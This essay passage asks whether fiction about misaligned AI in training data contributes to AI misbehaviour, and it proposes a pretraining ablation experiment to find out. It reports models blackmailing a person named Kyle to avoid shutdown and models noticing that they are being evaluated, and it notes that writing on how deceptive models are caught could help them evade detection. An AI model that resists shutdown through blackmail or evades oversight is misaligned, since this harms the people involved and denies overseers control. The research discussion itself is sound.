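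In a comment on Transformer's article, a science-fiction writer argued instead that real AIs would resist being switched off for the same reason as Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, because it serves their goals. Some of the text that models wrote before blackmailing Kyle fits this explanation, since they reasoned that they could not serve American interests after being shut down. But a model could also have learned that reasoning from stories or from philosophers. Fiction probably contributed something to the blackmail, as one part of a much larger body of writing about dangerous AI and about villains in general, but present evidence does not show how much.

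### An experiment that would isolate fiction

Soon after Turner's article appeared, one reader suggested fine-tuning a small model on gloomy essays or short stories about misaligned AI to see whether it became more misaligned. The reply, in the comments on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, was that similar evidence already existed and that it would be more useful to mix such text into the pretraining data. To measure the effect of fiction alone, researchers would also have to separate it from other writing about dangerous AI.

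Researchers could sort human-written text about dangerous AI into fiction and non-fiction, then pretrain one model on everything, one without the fiction, one without the non-fiction, and one without either. They would replace whatever they removed with the same amount of fiction or non-fiction on other subjects, so that a model without *2001* would still see plenty of novels. Suppose the blackmail rates were 60% with everything, 50% without the fiction, 40% without the non-fiction and 30% without either. Removing fiction would then reduce blackmail by ten percentage points whether or not the non-fiction was there, and removing non-fiction would reduce it by twenty. If removing fiction made a difference only when the non-fiction was also removed, the model could evidently have learned the same lesson from either.

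Two more versions of the experiment would show which features of the stories matter. In one, researchers would keep the plots but replace the AI villains with human ones. In the other, they would retell the same events as dry reports. If the reports did as much harm as the stories, it would be unfair to blame storytelling.

Researchers should give all the models the same post-training, once with safety examples that involve tools and once without. If the hypothesis is right, the stories will matter mainly when those examples are missing. For the final tests, researchers should use situations unlike any in the training text and check how often the models suspect they are being tested.

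They should also train each version several times, because two models trained on the same text can turn out differently by chance. At Tice and colleagues' prices, five copies of each of the four main versions would cost $700,000. A large company could afford that, but models of that size cannot manage an email account well enough to take the blackmail test, so the real experiment would need larger models and cost much more.

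Separating fiction from non-fiction might be the hardest part. *AI 2027* is a story full of forecasts, the paperclip maximiser is a philosopher's thought experiment, and a review of *The Terminator* is non-fiction that retells the plot. The researchers would have to classify such texts before seeing any results. Otherwise, they could reclassify them until they got the answer they expected.

### Should authors change what they write?

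Some readers of Turner's article thought that people who write about misaligned AI have a responsibility to keep their work out of training data, for instance by blocking the programs that collect text from websites. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) mentions a warning by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic that the problem may get much worse once models start to classify themselves as superhuman AIs, because text about superhuman AIs is much darker than text about chatbots.

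A novelist who stopped writing about evil computers would make almost no difference to what AI models learn. A novel of 100,000 words is roughly 130,000 tokens, about a four-millionth of the text on which Tice and colleagues pretrained their small models. The extra 1% they added was equivalent to more than 38,000 novels. Large companies train on trillions of tokens, which would still include the existing stories about HAL and Skynet and all the reviews, jokes and essays about them.

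The companies have better options because they choose the text. They can filter out stories about bad AIs, or label them as bad so that the model learns to tell the difference. They can also add good examples, which worked far better than filtering in Tice and colleagues' experiment. Doing both was only slightly better than adding good examples alone, and that advantage largely disappeared after post-training. Removing every story about a rebellious computer would therefore take a lot of work for little benefit, and might discard examples that can teach a model what to avoid.

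An author who wanted to help could still write about AIs that face temptation and inner conflict, which are ordinary material for a novel. Many of Tice and colleagues' good documents describe an AI that considers doing something wrong and decides against it, and Anthropic got its best results from text that gives the reasons for a choice.

The case for restraint is stronger for some technical writing than for fiction. A detailed account of how researchers catch deceptive models could help a model avoid being caught, much more than a novel about a murderous spaceship computer would. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety research nonprofit, told Transformer that if companies filtered out discussion of security measures, an AI would have to work out for itself how to get round them, and would be more likely to make a mistake that people could notice. Redwood had found that Claude Sonnet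 4.5 mentioned being tested in more than 80% of runs of some evaluations, while the older Sonnet 4 did so in fewer than 10%, probably because the newer model had seen similar tests in training. Researchers can still publish accounts of their methods for each other if companies leave them out of the training text.

Asking authors to write nicer robots would also make the wrong people responsible for how AI models behave. IFLScience's *Anthropic thinks their chatbot chooses evil* points out that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who alleged that it had used their books without permission. Those authors did not write their books to instruct a machine. One commenter on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* worried that people would use the hypothesis as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against anyone who warns about AI, by claiming that the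 warnings are the real danger. If authors stopped writing such stories, people would lose the warnings, and the models would hardly change.

The *AI 2027* team suggested giving an AI a million stories in which AIs behave well and cooperate with humans. Anthropic has shown that a language model can write thousands of such stories, so companies don't need novelists to write them. Human readers may need novelists more than the companies do, since the students in Budapest found a good future with AI much harder to describe than a bad one.
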